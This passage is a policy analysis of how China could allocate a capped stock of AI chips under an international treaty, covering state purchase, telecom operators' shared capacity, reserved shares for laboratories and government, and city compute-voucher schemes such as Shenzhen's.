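The state could also buy companies' chips through voluntary sales, which need only a contract and a budget. At the price Scher and colleagues use, a million H100-equivalents would cost about 210 billion yuan, less than a quarter of China's expected AI investment in 2026.

Buying the chips would give officials much more control later, because the state could rent them to different users each year without having to take anything from anyone. It would also give holders of smuggled chips a way to sell them quietly, especially if the buyer didn't ask where the chips came from.

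But the price is probably too low. Once a cap makes chips scarce, a chip with the right to use it is worth more than the hardware alone, so Alibaba would not sell at the old price. Companies would also sell their worst chips first. If the state paid by rated speed, they would keep their H20s and sell chips with slower memory. Officials could get better chips by inviting sealed offers for each model, but they would still end up with the ones that companies valued least. Compulsory purchase would solve that problem, but it would require a new law and seriously frighten private investors, whose money the start-ups need.

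### Limiting new purchases only

Beijing would probably start by rationing new chips and giving companies grandfathered allowances for the ones they already hold, because this is the easiest course. It already rations new Nvidia chips through customs and an approval system, and it could extend the approvals to Huawei's customers by controlling sales from a few factories.

If chips last five years, a fixed national stock of 2.6 million H100-equivalents would need about 520,000 replacements a year, almost exactly Huawei's estimated output in 2025. Chinese factories would soon make more chips than the country was allowed to install, and chipmakers would press Beijing to retire old Nvidia chips sooner to make room.

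Companies would respond by keeping old equipment in service. They could replace a server part by part and call it a repair, so officials would need to record each chip's serial number. Companies would also rush to buy before the rule took effect. Officials could announce the limit and its start date together, and refuse to treat anything ordered after the announcement as an existing holding. Domestic factories already have more orders than they can fill, which would limit the rush.

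Newer developers would suffer most. Each of the gigawatt centres that DeepSeek and Z.ai are building could run more than 600,000 H100s. Huawei's chips are less power-efficient, so a centre filled with them would have less computing power. Filling one centre could take most of the country's replacement chips for a year. Beijing would have approved these projects before the cap, and would then have to either leave the new buildings half empty or let two companies take nearly all the new chips.

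## Running shared capacity through the state telecom operators

A developer that could not get its own chips under a cap would have to rent them. Officials could make Alibaba and its rivals rent some out, but state-owned companies would resist less. The state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, have AI chips, a national network, and software that sends customers' jobs to free machines.

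### What the operators own

China Mobile has the most AI capacity of the state telecom operators. Its *2026 Interim Results* (2026) reports 112.7 EFLOPS at FP16 at the end of June, including capacity it rents from others. The company had reported 92.5 EFLOPS for 2025. The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026) lists several clusters of more than 10,000 chips, 12 regional AI centres and 1,500 small "edge" sites near users.

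China Telecom owned 70.8 EFLOPS in June, after adding 24.8 in six months, according to its *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). It has four clusters of 10,000 chips, built from several kinds of chip. China Unicom has more than 45 EFLOPS, according to *中国联通上半年营业收入2014亿元* (2026), a report on 新华网, the state news agency's website.

| Operator | AI capacity, EFLOPS | Share of national total | Reported use | Scheduling platform |
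|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 112.7 | 5.2% | over 90% | Computing Network Brain |
| China Telecom | 70.8 | 3.2% | 94% | Xirang |
| China Unicom | over 45 | 2.1% | over 74%, probably of racks | Xingluo |

The official national total for the same date was 2,185 EFLOPS, so the three operators' share is:

(112.7 + 70.8 + 45) ÷ 2,185 ≈ 10.5 percent

That is about 230,000 H100-equivalents. The share could be a little lower, because only China Mobile states the precision it counted at. If the other two counted at FP8, the share would be about 8 percent. China Mobile may also rent some of its capacity from one of the others, which would count those chips twice.

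A tenth is much less than the operators' share of the country's data-centre capacity, which is about a third. China Telecom alone reports nearly 8 gigawatts. Its AI chips would draw only about 0.1 gigawatts if they were all H100s, and a few times that if they were less efficient domestic chips. Most of the rest must power ordinary servers and machines that belong to tenants. The operators are therefore landlords to many of the companies whose chips a cap would cover. They meter each tenant's electricity and can cut it off, so Beijing could use them to enforce allowances on far more chips than they own.

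### Links and scheduling platforms

China Unicom has built a 400-gigabit optical network between the national hubs. China Telecom has a new national backbone of eight north–south and eight east–west cable routes. China Mobile says data takes less than 12 milliseconds on average to travel between its computing sites.

These links are fast enough to move work from one hub to another. China Unicom's model platform holds more than 500 terabytes of datasets, and one 400-gigabit channel could carry all of it across the country in under three hours. But the links are far too slow to join distant clusters into one machine for ordinary training. A 400-gigabit channel carries 0.05 terabytes per second each way, while a single H100 can exchange 0.9 terabytes per second with neighbouring chips. An operator with 5,000 free chips in Guizhou and 5,000 in Inner Mongolia can serve two customers who need 5,000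 each, but probably not one who needs 10,000.

The scheduling platforms decide where each job runs. China Telecom has been working on them since at least 2023. *CAICT, China Telecom Unveil Country's First National Computing Power Scheduling Platform* (Liao, 2023) describes a system linked to the clouds of China Telecom, Huawei and Alibaba. The current platform, Xirang 2.0, handles more than 20 types of chip. Customers can use it both to manage their own machines and to rent others.

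China Telecom counts more than 118.8 EFLOPS on its platform. Other owners have connected about 48 of those, equal to 2.2 percent of the national total. That figure would be far larger if Alibaba and Huawei had connected most of their chips in the three years since Liao's report. They have probably connected only a small part, as one would expect, because they compete with China Telecom for cloud customers and don't want it to see how busy their machines are.

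### The 2 trillion yuan draft

Beijing has been considering a much larger role for the operators. In 2025 Reuters reported that MIIT was working with all three on a state-run cloud that would sell spare capacity from local-government data centres. *China plans national network to sell excess data centre capacity*, Developing Telecoms' summary of the report, says the government had licensed at least 7,000 data centres since 2022. The state wanted to find customers for data centres that local governments had already paid for.

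Bloomberg reported in June 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NDRC was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). The network would join the country's scattered sites into one grid by 2028, and China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it. Domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including the AI chips.

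That was a draft, and its terms may have changed since June. MIIT published a separate plan in September. China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026) describes that plan's network of hub, regional and edge sites, which resembles the NDRC's grid. But MIIT's 3.8 trillion yuan also covers things like mobile networks and broadband, so adding the two sums together or treating one as an update of the other would be a mistake.

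The operators could not pay for the NDRC's plan themselves, as it works out to 400 billion yuan a year. In the first half of 2026, the three spent 117.5 billion yuan on all investment, including phone masts, an annual rate of about 235 billion. Most of the money would have to come from the state or lenders, and whoever provided it would presumably have a say in who used the chips.

The plan would also be very hard to carry out under a tight cap. If half the money went on chips, at the price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s, it would buy about 4.8 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the official national stock in June 2026. Under a cap near the present stock, Beijing would have to shrink the plan drastically or take chips from private companies for it. The draft is therefore better evidence of whom the NDRC trusts to run a shared network than of how many chips the operators would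 get.

The 2028 date is also probably less significant than it seems. Gao Wen, who described the roadmap for the national network, thought it could take one or two decades before computing jobs moved freely between providers. By 2028 an operator might be able to see most of the connected chips and rent out some of them, which would be enough for a simple rationing system.

### How an operator would ration chips

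Renting chips from an operator would become more like applying for a permit, because every chip an operator rented out would use up part of the national allowance. Chinese officials have not had to design such a procedure, but existing records and platforms suggest how it might work.

A customer would apply to the operator's local branch or through its cloud website, giving the number and type of chips, the dates and the purpose. The operator could easily check the customer's identity, because data centres in cities such as Xiamen already report each customer's company registration number. Start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses would apply because they had no allowance of their own. Alibaba and ByteDance would apply too if the rent was low enough. A sensible first rule would let a company with its own allowance rent from the shared pool only if it gave up the same amount of that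 allowance.

Somebody would then have to set the price. China Mobile took in 5.3 billion yuan from intelligent computing services in the first half of 2026, or about 12 yuan per hour for each H100-equivalent of its average capacity. That estimate is rough, because the revenue may include more than rent and China Mobile uses some of the chips itself. Under a tight cap, the market price might rise to, say, 30 yuan. The operators would want to charge that much, but the small users the pool was meant to help could not pay it. The NDRC, which already writes the rules for electricity prices, would probably set a maximum price.

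A maximum price creates a queue. If an operator has 10,000 free chips and customers want 25,000 at 12 yuan, it has to turn down or delay requests for 15,000. It could serve customers in order of application, hold a lottery, or follow a list of state priorities. Without a set rule, its sales staff would probably favour large customers with long contracts, because they take less work and keep the machines full.

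The low price would also make a place in the queue valuable. A customer who rented 1,000 chips at 12 yuan an hour and secretly resold the time at 30 would make about 158 million yuan a year. Operators would need to check that customers ran their own work, and Beijing would need to watch for managers who sold places in the queue. Publishing the list of customers and refusals would help with both, but it would be a change for Beijing, which decided in private who could buy H200 chips.

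The treaty would require operators to refuse some customers. If the treaty banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, an operator would have to notice when a customer was approaching the limit. A thousand H100s running at a third of their rated speed would reach it in about five weeks. A developer could train for three weeks with China Mobile, save the half-finished model and continue with China Telecom, and neither operator would see a run above the limit. The operators would therefore have to share records of their customers and those customers' subsidiaries.

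### What the operators' owners reward

The operators answer to SASAC, the state-asset regulator, and also have shareholders in Hong Kong. Neither SASAC nor the shareholders have much reason to care whether a small laboratory in Gansu gets its chips.

China Telecom reports that SASAC gave top grades to the company's cloud research base and to the research consortium it leads, and praised two of its AI datasets and its use of AI to run its network. These honours reward home-grown technology and showcase projects. An operator that wanted more of them would give its best clusters to domestic-chip demonstrations and to state companies whose projects make good examples.

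The operators' shareholders want profits, but profits are falling. China Unicom's net profit fell by 34.6 percent in the first half of 2026, according to China Unicom (2026). China Telecom's fell by about 15 percent and China Mobile's by 6.3 percent, partly because of a change in value-added tax. Computing is one of the few fast-growing parts of the business. An operator that had to rent out chips at 12 yuan when the market would pay 30 would give up its best source of growth, and would look for ways around the rule, such as selling "premium support" that customers had to buy.

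SASAC could change this by grading operators on how many outside users they served and how long those users waited. But an operator could then split one customer into ten accounts, so SASAC would have to count users by company registration number.

### Reasons to use the operators

China Mobile has computing sites in every province and 33.8 million government and business customers. A small factory that wants to run an AI model probably already buys its internet connection from one of the three state operators, so it would not need a new supplier.

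Beijing appoints the operators' chairmen, and the operators spend money where the state wants it. China Unicom raised its investment in computing by more than 80 percent while its profit fell by a third, and 新华网 presents the spending as part of the state's plan for six national networks. This suggests obedience, but the operators also have a commercial motive. China Mobile told investors in August that demand for computing power exceeded supply, according to 钛媒体's *中国移动上半年资本开支610亿元，算力投入大幅加码、通信网投入收缩* (2026). The company spent 15.6 billion yuan on computing in six months, 6.5 billion more than a year earlier, and cut spending on its communications network by 4.1 billion.

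The operators already measure each customer's use for billing, and officials could turn those records into allowance accounts fairly quickly. A treaty partner could also inspect a few large campuses more easily than thousands of local sites, although it would still want its own meters.

### Reasons not to

There is reason to doubt that the state telecom operators can run AI clusters as well as the companies that train China's best models, though the evidence is indirect. The operators' online model shops, which list 142 models at China Telecom and more than 200 at China Unicom, mostly sell other companies' work. China Mobile told an AI conference in July that its own Jiutian model ranked second in the world among lightweight models, but it has only 35 billion parameters.

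The chips are a more serious problem. If the operators' chips were all domestic and lost as much speed in practice as Huawei's 910C does, their 230,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of about 180,000. Clusters that mix several types of chip lose more, because in ordinary training every chip waits for the slowest one. China Unicom says its platform has trained models across regions on mixed chips in production, but customers will care about how long a job takes, and most would rather have 5,000 identical chips in one building.

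The operators sell AI services that compete with those of the companies they would supply. China Mobile's assistant, Lingxi, has more than 130 million monthly users, over a third as many as ByteDance's Doubao. China Telecom trains its Xingchen models and sells tokens in packages, as phone companies do with data. It has also invested in two Chinese chip designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, so it has a financial reason to fill the shared pool with their chips.

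Under a cap, rivals could not rent any chip that China Mobile kept for Lingxi. Applicants would also have to tell a competitor what they planned to build and when. Officials could limit these conflicts by fixing how many chips each operator may use itself, and by putting the rationing in a separate company with its own staff and accounts. China Mobile moved the other way this year by setting up an Office of Computing Power to bring planning, scheduling and operations together.

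Critics of state-run computing often cite Reuters' figure of 20 to 30 percent use, but that figure describes the data-centre industry broadly, and many of the weakest sites belong to local governments. The state telecom operators report much higher rates. Those rates may overstate use, since Xiamen's rules count a chip as used once a customer has rented it, and China Mobile's figure covers only the resources it has in service. Still, China Mobile's revenue per chip suggests that customers are paying for most of its chips.

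If China Mobile and China Telecom really use 90 and 94 percent of their AI capacity, they have at most about 16,000 H100-equivalents to spare. That is less than 1 percent of the national stock in June, too little to start a shared pool. The pool would need chips from half-empty local centres, which are often old or badly located, or a share of each year's new supply. Officials could also refuse to renew the leases of large customers with their own allowances, and give those chips to smaller users as the leases ended.

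### Compared with the private clouds

China Mobile now ranks with the largest private clouds. It was among China's top three public cloud providers by revenue for the first time in the second half of 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that the company cites. China Mobile gives only its rank and no market shares, so it could still be far behind the market leader.

Rank by public cloud revenue is a poor guide to AI chip capacity, because that revenue includes ordinary storage and web hosting and leaves out the chips that the platforms keep for their own models. The operators' own sales figures are not much more useful, because each operator counts cloud revenue differently. China Telecom reports 61.8 billion yuan of cloud revenue for the first half of 2026, more than the 52.9 billion that China Mobile reports for cloud and data centres together.

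Comparing chip counts is rougher but more relevant. A single site in Ulanqab that may belong to ByteDance holds an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, more than half as many as the three operators have nationwide. On these numbers, the operators could supply many small users but not several developers training very large models at once. Moonshot and Z.ai would still have to rent from private clouds or get their own allowances.

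Private clouds could also run a shared pool, and they have better software. But they have the same conflict of interest, since Alibaba and Tencent train their own models and would be rationing chips to their rivals. Beijing would probably still choose the operators, because it can replace an operator's chairman who ignores the rules. It might then hire engineers from Alibaba or Huawei to run the clusters while the operators keep ownership.

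## Reserving capacity for state laboratories and government users

Some public users would object to waiting behind paying customers for a telecom operator's chips. Beijing could respond with a set-aside, a part of the allowance that officials reserve for named users before dividing the rest. The main candidates are state laboratories, universities, government offices and the armed forces. Although the state founded and funds the laboratories, they would probably get only a small protected share, and private companies would keep most of the chips.

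### The main laboratories

Little is public about what the laboratories' backers pay for computing, so the table gives no amounts.

| Laboratory | State backers | AI computing power | Recent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Guangdong and Shenzhen governments | Cloud Brain III, 16,000 PFLOPS when complete | Peng Cheng Mind, a language model (2023); national prize for Cloud Brain (July 2026) |
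| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai government | No recent public figure | Intern-S1-Pro, a science model (February 2026) |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing government, science ministry | No recent public figure | Emu3.5, a model for text, images and video (October 2025) |
| Zhejiang Lab, Hangzhou | Zhejiang government, with Zhejiang University and Alibaba | No recent public figure | 12 satellites carrying AI chips (May 2025) |

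Peng Cheng's machines are the best documented. *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (Shenzhen Daily, 2020) gave the planned capacity of Cloud Brain II as up to 1,000 PFLOPS. In November 2023 the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, said its successor, Cloud Brain III, would use Huawei's Ascend 910C and reach up to 16,000 PFLOPS, according to *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (Caixin, 2023). In June 2026 the business news service Yicai still described 16,000 PFLOPS as the capacity of the finished machine, so the laboratory had presumably not installed all the chips by then, although Cloud Brain III is on the national list of major science facilities. If the figure is at FP16, the finished machine will equal about 16,000 H100s.

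Peng Cheng's own researchers would not use all the capacity reserved for it. Gao (2020), in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, described the laboratory's task as providing computing power, data and models to the AI community. *Shenzhen Special Zone Daily* (2026) reports that the Cloud Brain design led to 25 city computing centres and supports more than half of China's home-grown large models, including iFlytek's and China Mobile's. For the share of models, the newspaper is probably counting any that use the same chips and software as Cloud Brain.

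Shanghai AI Laboratory focuses on AI for science. Its Intern-S1-Pro model has a trillion parameters but uses only about 22 billion of them on any one problem, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). In July the laboratory released a platform that takes researchers from a hypothesis to an experimental test (Yicai, citing Xinhua). A day later, it and four other research bodies partnered with the computing arm of SenseTime, a private AI company, according to the technology site Leiphone (2026). The laboratory may therefore depend partly on a private supplier.

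Zhejiang Lab's satellites matter little for now because the first 12 together perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, less than three H100s at eight-bit precision. However, inspectors could not visit them.

Beijing has also created a tier of national laboratories for strategic research and publishes little about their budgets. Several work in fields such as energy or biology and would want computing power for that work.

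### How researchers get computing time

Researchers can use their own institution's machines, rent chips with grant money, or apply for time on a national or city-built system. No public figures show how much research computing goes through each route. The capacity of the main systems gives a rough idea, though companies also use some of them.

| Route | Example | Capacity, EFLOPS | Share of September 2026 total |
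|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own machine | Cloud Brain III, when complete | 16 | 0.6% |
| City-built centre | Beijing's public platform | over 10 | 0.4% |
| City-built centre | Shenzhen's domestic-chip cluster | 14 | 0.5% |
| National supercomputing network | Sugon 8000 | perhaps 80 | 3% |
| University cluster | HKUST's Guangzhou campus | about 0.5 | 0.02% |

The Beijing figure comes from the Beijing government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025), and the platform has probably grown since. The Shenzhen figure comes from DIGITIMES and combines two phases.

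The Sugon 8000 entry is the least certain. The table assumes that each of its 100,000 domestic chips is as fast as a 910C, which may overstate their speed. Sugon says the system will serve research institutions, universities, companies and individuals (Wang and Ma, 2026, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*). China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) describes a Sugon cluster in Zhengzhou dedicated to AI for science, which may be an earlier stage of the same system.

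Private developers already use Sugon 8000. Li Bin of Sugon told the newspaper 中国证券报 (2026) that leading Chinese model companies had completed training runs on about 10,000 of its chips. Engineering problems had so far prevented any model from running on all 100,000. Sugon plans to build a second system of the same size with a Beijing institute for AI in science.

City computing centres also serve a mix of users. The trade site ITBear reported that in June 2026 a company owned by Shenzhen's city government and several universities post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a private company's model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

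Universities have many small clusters. HKUST(GZ)'s *Platform Introduction* lists 544 chips with a combined speed of 1,051 PFLOPS at FP16, or 1.93 PFLOPS per chip. That is about twice an H100's speed, so the university is probably using the doubled figure Nvidia quotes for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. A planner who accepted such figures would credit universities with twice as many chips as they have. If each of the 147 universities in China's elite funding programme had a cluster of this size, they would hold about 80,000 chips, or 3 percent of the national stock.

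Under a cap, funding agencies would have to award researchers computing time as well as money. At about 12 yuan an hour each, 5 million yuan rents 48 H100-equivalents for a year, but only if somebody has chips to rent out. Existing grants also don't clearly favour state bodies. When the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) offered support for work on 22 computing technologies, companies and public institutions applied on the same terms.

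Supercomputing centres might give state laboratories and government users computing power that a cap doesn't cover. In June 2026 TOP500 (2026) ranked a machine at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen first in the world, at 2,198 PFLOPS on its 64-bit test. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, says the centre designed and built it with a city cloud-computing company and other partners. The list shows some 45,000 processors and no separate accelerators, so a treaty that counted only accelerators would leave the machine out. If its speed doubled each time the number of bits halved, it would reach about 11 EFLOPS at FP16, two thirds of Cloud Brain III's planned capacity.

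### The armed forces and government offices

The armed forces would probably get their chips before any laboratory did. The NDRC, which answers to the State Council, could not cut a military request on its own authority, because the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and attack. Beijing publishes no figure for the chips they hold.

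Some laboratories may also do military work. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its list of restricted foreign organisations, alleging that it developed large models for military purposes. BAAI rejected the allegation. A treaty partner that believed it would treat chips reserved for BAAI as military chips and ask to inspect them.

Inspectors could estimate an upper limit for a secret military reserve by subtracting the chips they found at civilian sites from the total they expected in the country. The rest would be military, smuggled abroad, broken or hidden. The check would be weak at first, because estimates of China's existing stock vary widely. It would improve as inspectors built their own records of new chips.

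Ordinary government offices would need much less. Suppose China's roughly 8 million civil servants each used 50,000 tokens a day on a model with half a trillion parameters. At about 10^12 operations per token, serving them would take about 4,700 H100s running at full speed, or 14,000 running at a third of full speed. That is about half a percent of the national stock. Their 400 billion tokens a day would be about 0.3 percent of the 140 trillion that China was using daily in March 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). Offices that used AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, could use many times more.

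### Would the laboratories come first?

China might reserve computing power for state laboratories because it has more control over them than over companies. The state can appoint a laboratory's director, choose its projects and keep its results secret, which is much harder to do at Alibaba. China's science law, revised in 2021, calls for national laboratories in fields that affect national security and for stable funding to support them. Party leaders also speak of a "new whole-nation system" that concentrates money and talent on technologies China cannot buy abroad. A laboratory could argue that computing power is now one of those technologies.

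The laboratories also do work that private companies have less reason to pay for, such as building models for chemistry or materials research. Allocating capacity to the highest bidder would leave that work out.

But the strongest Chinese models come from private companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Intern-S1-Pro, though size is a poor measure of quality. In July 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV put Kimi K3 first in its list of achievements at Shanghai's AI conference, which shows that state media count a private company's model as a national success. The Party's own list of "strategic" scientific forces includes leading technology companies alongside national laboratories, so the whole-nation slogan could justify giving chips to either.

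Current policy also stresses use across the economy. Science and Technology Daily's account of the national computing network mentions small firms, factories and county clinics, and treats scientific research as one use among several. Officials who wanted to reserve a large share for laboratories would have to explain why hospitals and manufacturers should wait.

The rationing of Nvidia's H200 is better evidence than the slogans. When Beijing conditionally approved purchases, all four buyers that Reuters named were private companies. This evidence is imperfect, because Washington would probably have refused licences for many state laboratories and Beijing wants them to use domestic chips. Still, officials had a chance to keep scarce chips for state users and instead approved private buyers.

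A small set-aside would take few chips from companies. If laboratories and universities held 2 percent of the national stock and Beijing reserved 5 percent for them, everyone else's share would fall from 98 to 95 percent, and each company would lose about 3 percent of its chips. If Beijing reserved 20 percent, each would lose about 18 percent, and the companies would fight that because they are already short of chips. Dowson Tong, a senior Tencent executive, told China Securities Journal that the company had never had quite enough computing power. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, partly because it could not buy chips.

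Officials therefore have good reason to protect the laboratories' current capacity and perhaps add a little. A treaty that also capped training runs would strengthen the case for this. At a third of its planned speed, Cloud Brain III could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest that Scher and colleagues would allow, in just over two days, so Peng Cheng would not need a bigger machine to train the largest legal model.

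### Safety research

Safety researchers could also ask for a reserved share, because a treaty meant to prevent dangerous AI would give Beijing a reason to support research into those dangers.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest claim to reserved capacity. In *“AGI4S六问”之再思考*, its director, 周 (2026), called for scientific AI that researchers can trust. In July 2025 the laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Shanghai's industrial plan for 2026 to 2030 includes facilities for testing AI, according to 界面新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site. The plan could give safety researchers a place to work, but they would still need chips.

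AI safety is a small part of the research at one leading Chinese institute. The *IIIS Academic Newsletter* (2026), which summarises Tsinghua IIIS's work from January to June, has 32 pages on AI, of which 3 cover safety and 13 cover large models. With so few projects, safety researchers might struggle to win a computing allowance against colleagues who build models.

State laboratories and government users would not need much computing power. Running 10 billion tokens through a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 10^22 operations, which a thousand H100s at a third of their rated speed could complete in about eight hours. A few thousand chips would probably cover a lot of testing, though research that retrains large models would need more. Policy research, such as the Fudan University report on global AI governance by 姚 and colleagues (2026), needs hardly any.

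Deciding what counts as safety research is harder. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so officials could use a safety allowance for cyber defence or for checking chatbots for banned political content. Developers could also describe ordinary work on model reliability as safety research. A committee would have to approve individual projects, preferably with members who don't work for the applicants.

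### Decisions that would show priority

Officials often praise state laboratories, so another speech would be weak evidence of who gets the chips. An NDRC order that reserved, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents for named laboratories before setting provincial quotas would be strong evidence that the laboratories have priority. An instruction for them to apply to China Mobile like other customers would be evidence against this.

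Cloud Brain III could provide an early test of whether officials favor state laboratories. If Beijing froze the national stock of chips before Peng Cheng had finished the machine, each chip added there would have to replace one somewhere else. Officials would show a clear preference for the laboratory if they made a private company give up chips so that Peng Cheng could finish. They could also let the laboratory install only the chips it could obtain by retiring its older machines.

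Budgets would show whether the government meant any priority to last. A laboratory that received money for computing one year at a time could lose that funding in the next budget, while a five-year grant of both money and chips would be much harder to take back.

Access to Sugon 8000 might best show whether state laboratories get priority, because laboratories and companies can both apply. Suppose Shanghai AI Laboratory and Moonshot each wanted 10,000 of its chips for the same two months, and only 10,000 were free. If the operator regularly moved company jobs to make room for laboratory jobs in such cases, the laboratories would have priority even if Beijing had published no rule. Outsiders could check this if the computing hours each kind of user received were published.

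## Subsidising small users with compute vouchers

State laboratories could ask for a reserved share of a capped supply, but most small companies could not and would have to rent chips at prices raised by the cap. Chinese cities already help small companies with compute vouchers (算力券), which cover part of the cost of renting computing power. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* traces the vouchers to the NDRC's guidance for East Data, West Computing, written after a meeting in December 2023. The vouchers were meant to help companies pay for the capacity that the programme added.

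### Shenzhen's scheme, from application to payment

Shenzhen calls its version a training voucher (训力券). In December 2024 the city promised up to 500 million yuan a year for two years to support developing and training AI models, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). That amount is presumably the cap on voucher funding.

Any company, university or research institute that is a legal entity in Shenzhen can apply, whatever its size. Under the city's guide to the round that closed in November 2025, an applicant needed contracts to rent at least 500,000 yuan of AI computing a year. The rental had to be for training a large model or for test runs that check the training, not for serving customers with a finished model.

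Applicants must rent from a company on the city's list. Under the guide for providers, a listed company must operate in Shenzhen, hold a telecom licence, keep logs of customers' use and offer at least 300 PFLOPS at FP16, equivalent to about 300 H100s. The guide does not require the chips to be domestic or located in the city. A company cannot be both a provider and a voucher holder.

The applicant submits the contract, audited accounts, a tax certificate, a description of the work and its consent to an audit. It cannot use an agent. Officials check the papers, pay an outside body to verify them, publish the proposed awards for objections and then issue the vouchers. The whole process can take 60 working days. The 2026 checklist keeps most of these conditions.

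The voucher pays up to 50 percent of the contract, or 60 percent for a company less than a year old, and at most 10 million yuan a year per holder. (Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025) gives only the higher rate.)

Suppose a company signs a contract for 2 million yuan of computing power, covering half with a voucher and paying the other million itself. After the company trains its model, the provider claims the voucher's value from the city. At the 12 yuan an hour that China Mobile's revenue implies, 2 million yuan rents 19 H100-equivalents for a year. Running at a third of their rated speed, they can do about 2 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of what DeepSeek-R1 took to train.

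The city pays only for completed services. In the first redemption round of 2026, providers could claim from 13 March to 13 April for services completed by 12 April, according to the city's science and technology innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局, 2026). They had to submit invoices, proof that the customer had paid its share, records of the computing service and evidence of what the customer had trained. If the final bill came to 1.6 million yuan instead of 2 million, the city would pay 800,000. The provider and its customer could not own shares in each other or have similar ties. Officials can revoke awards obtained with false documents and bar serious offenders from public research funding.

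If vouchers cover 50 percent of rental costs, a budget of 500 million yuan supports 1 billion yuan of rental. At 12 yuan per H100-hour, that is about 83 million hours, or 9,500 H100-equivalents running for a year. This is under 0.4 percent of the national stock in September 2026. Fifty holders claiming the maximum would use up the budget.

### Other cities

The table compares the subsidies the same 2-million-yuan bill would receive elsewhere. The inland example, the Horinger platform near Hohhot, refunds money afterwards instead of issuing a voucher in advance.

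| Place | Share of bill | Limit per user per year | Subsidy on a 2-million-yuan bill | Conditions on providers or chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 50%, or 60% for new companies | 10 million yuan | 1 million yuan | Provider operates in Shenzhen |
| Shanghai | 30% | None in the city's summary | 600,000 yuan | None in the city's summary |
| Beijing | 25% | 200,000 yuan, or 500,000 in recognised incubators | 200,000 or 500,000 yuan | Provider operates in Beijing; city encourages domestic chips |
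| Horinger (Inner Mongolia) | 30% | 2 million yuan | 600,000 yuan | User rents through the Horinger platform |

Shanghai has the largest budget of these, at 600 million yuan. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) gives the subsidy rate as 30 percent, so the 80 percent in Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* is probably wrong. Start-ups in two Shanghai districts can get up to 1 million yuan. In July 2026 the city also offered up to 40 million yuan each to companies that rent computing power for industrial AI (Yicai Global, 2026), enough to pay for 200 of Beijing's ordinary vouchers.

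Beijing issued its first city-wide compute vouchers in September 2026, only to small technology companies and start-up teams. Companies claim them online until each batch runs out, and experts review every project before the city pays (Beijing Youth Daily, *北京首次发放“算力创新券”*, 2026).

Poorer inland cities have less to spend. Wuhan announced a 100-million-yuan scheme in June (钛媒体's *武汉拟发1亿元“算力券”*).

### Model vouchers, token vouchers and computing banks

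Many small companies want to use a model without training one. Model vouchers pay part of what they spend on a developer's finished model. Shanghai covers up to half, capped at 5 million yuan. Shenzhen covers up to 30 percent, normally no more than 1 million yuan, and pays the money to the user, according to its industry bureau (深圳市工业和信息化局). The models must be registered with China's internet regulator.

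Despite their name, the "model vouchers" that Jiangsu province introduced in October 2026 subsidise research. They cover 30 percent of the research spending of companies that develop models, up to 1 million yuan. The province ranks applicants by score and pays down the list until the money runs out. Its "token vouchers" are closer to ordinary compute vouchers. They pay up to half the cost of computing services for training models, running them or building AI agents, up to 5 million yuan, according to *三张补贴券为AI研发“精准加油”* (许, 2026). Unlike Shenzhen's vouchers, they can pay for serving customers.

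Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, has removed the long wait. On 14 July 2026 it opened a platform, run with JD Cloud, that deducts the subsidy each time a company calls a model. The zone's computers check the company's credit and other records automatically. The subsidy can reach 65 percent, and the zone plans to add compute vouchers (Beijing E-Town, 2026).

MIIT started a national campaign for small firms in April 2026 (Cheng 2026, *China explores 'token banks' for SMEs*). The ministry wants cheap computing services to reach at least 10 of 15 industry categories by the end of 2028. It encourages local governments to simplify voucher applications and providers to charge by the token. It also promotes "computing supermarkets", where companies rent from pooled capacity on demand. In September, the organisers of a national computing conference published a first list of services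 for small firms, which can rent chips through a special section of the ministry's platform (Yicai).

The ministry also wants to test "computing banks", where a company deposits computing capacity it isn't using and withdraws the same amount later. Idle chip-hours can't be stored, so if a factory with 100 chips deposits 800 chip-hours one night, the bank has to find another user that night. When the factory wants its hours back in December, the bank needs 800 free chip-hours. Under a tight cap, few chips would be idle, so the bank would have to keep a reserve or take hours from somebody else. Computing banks could still make better use of a fixed stock of chips by finding users for those that would otherwise be idle at night, though their managers should limit how much customers can withdraw at once.

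### What vouchers do to a fixed supply

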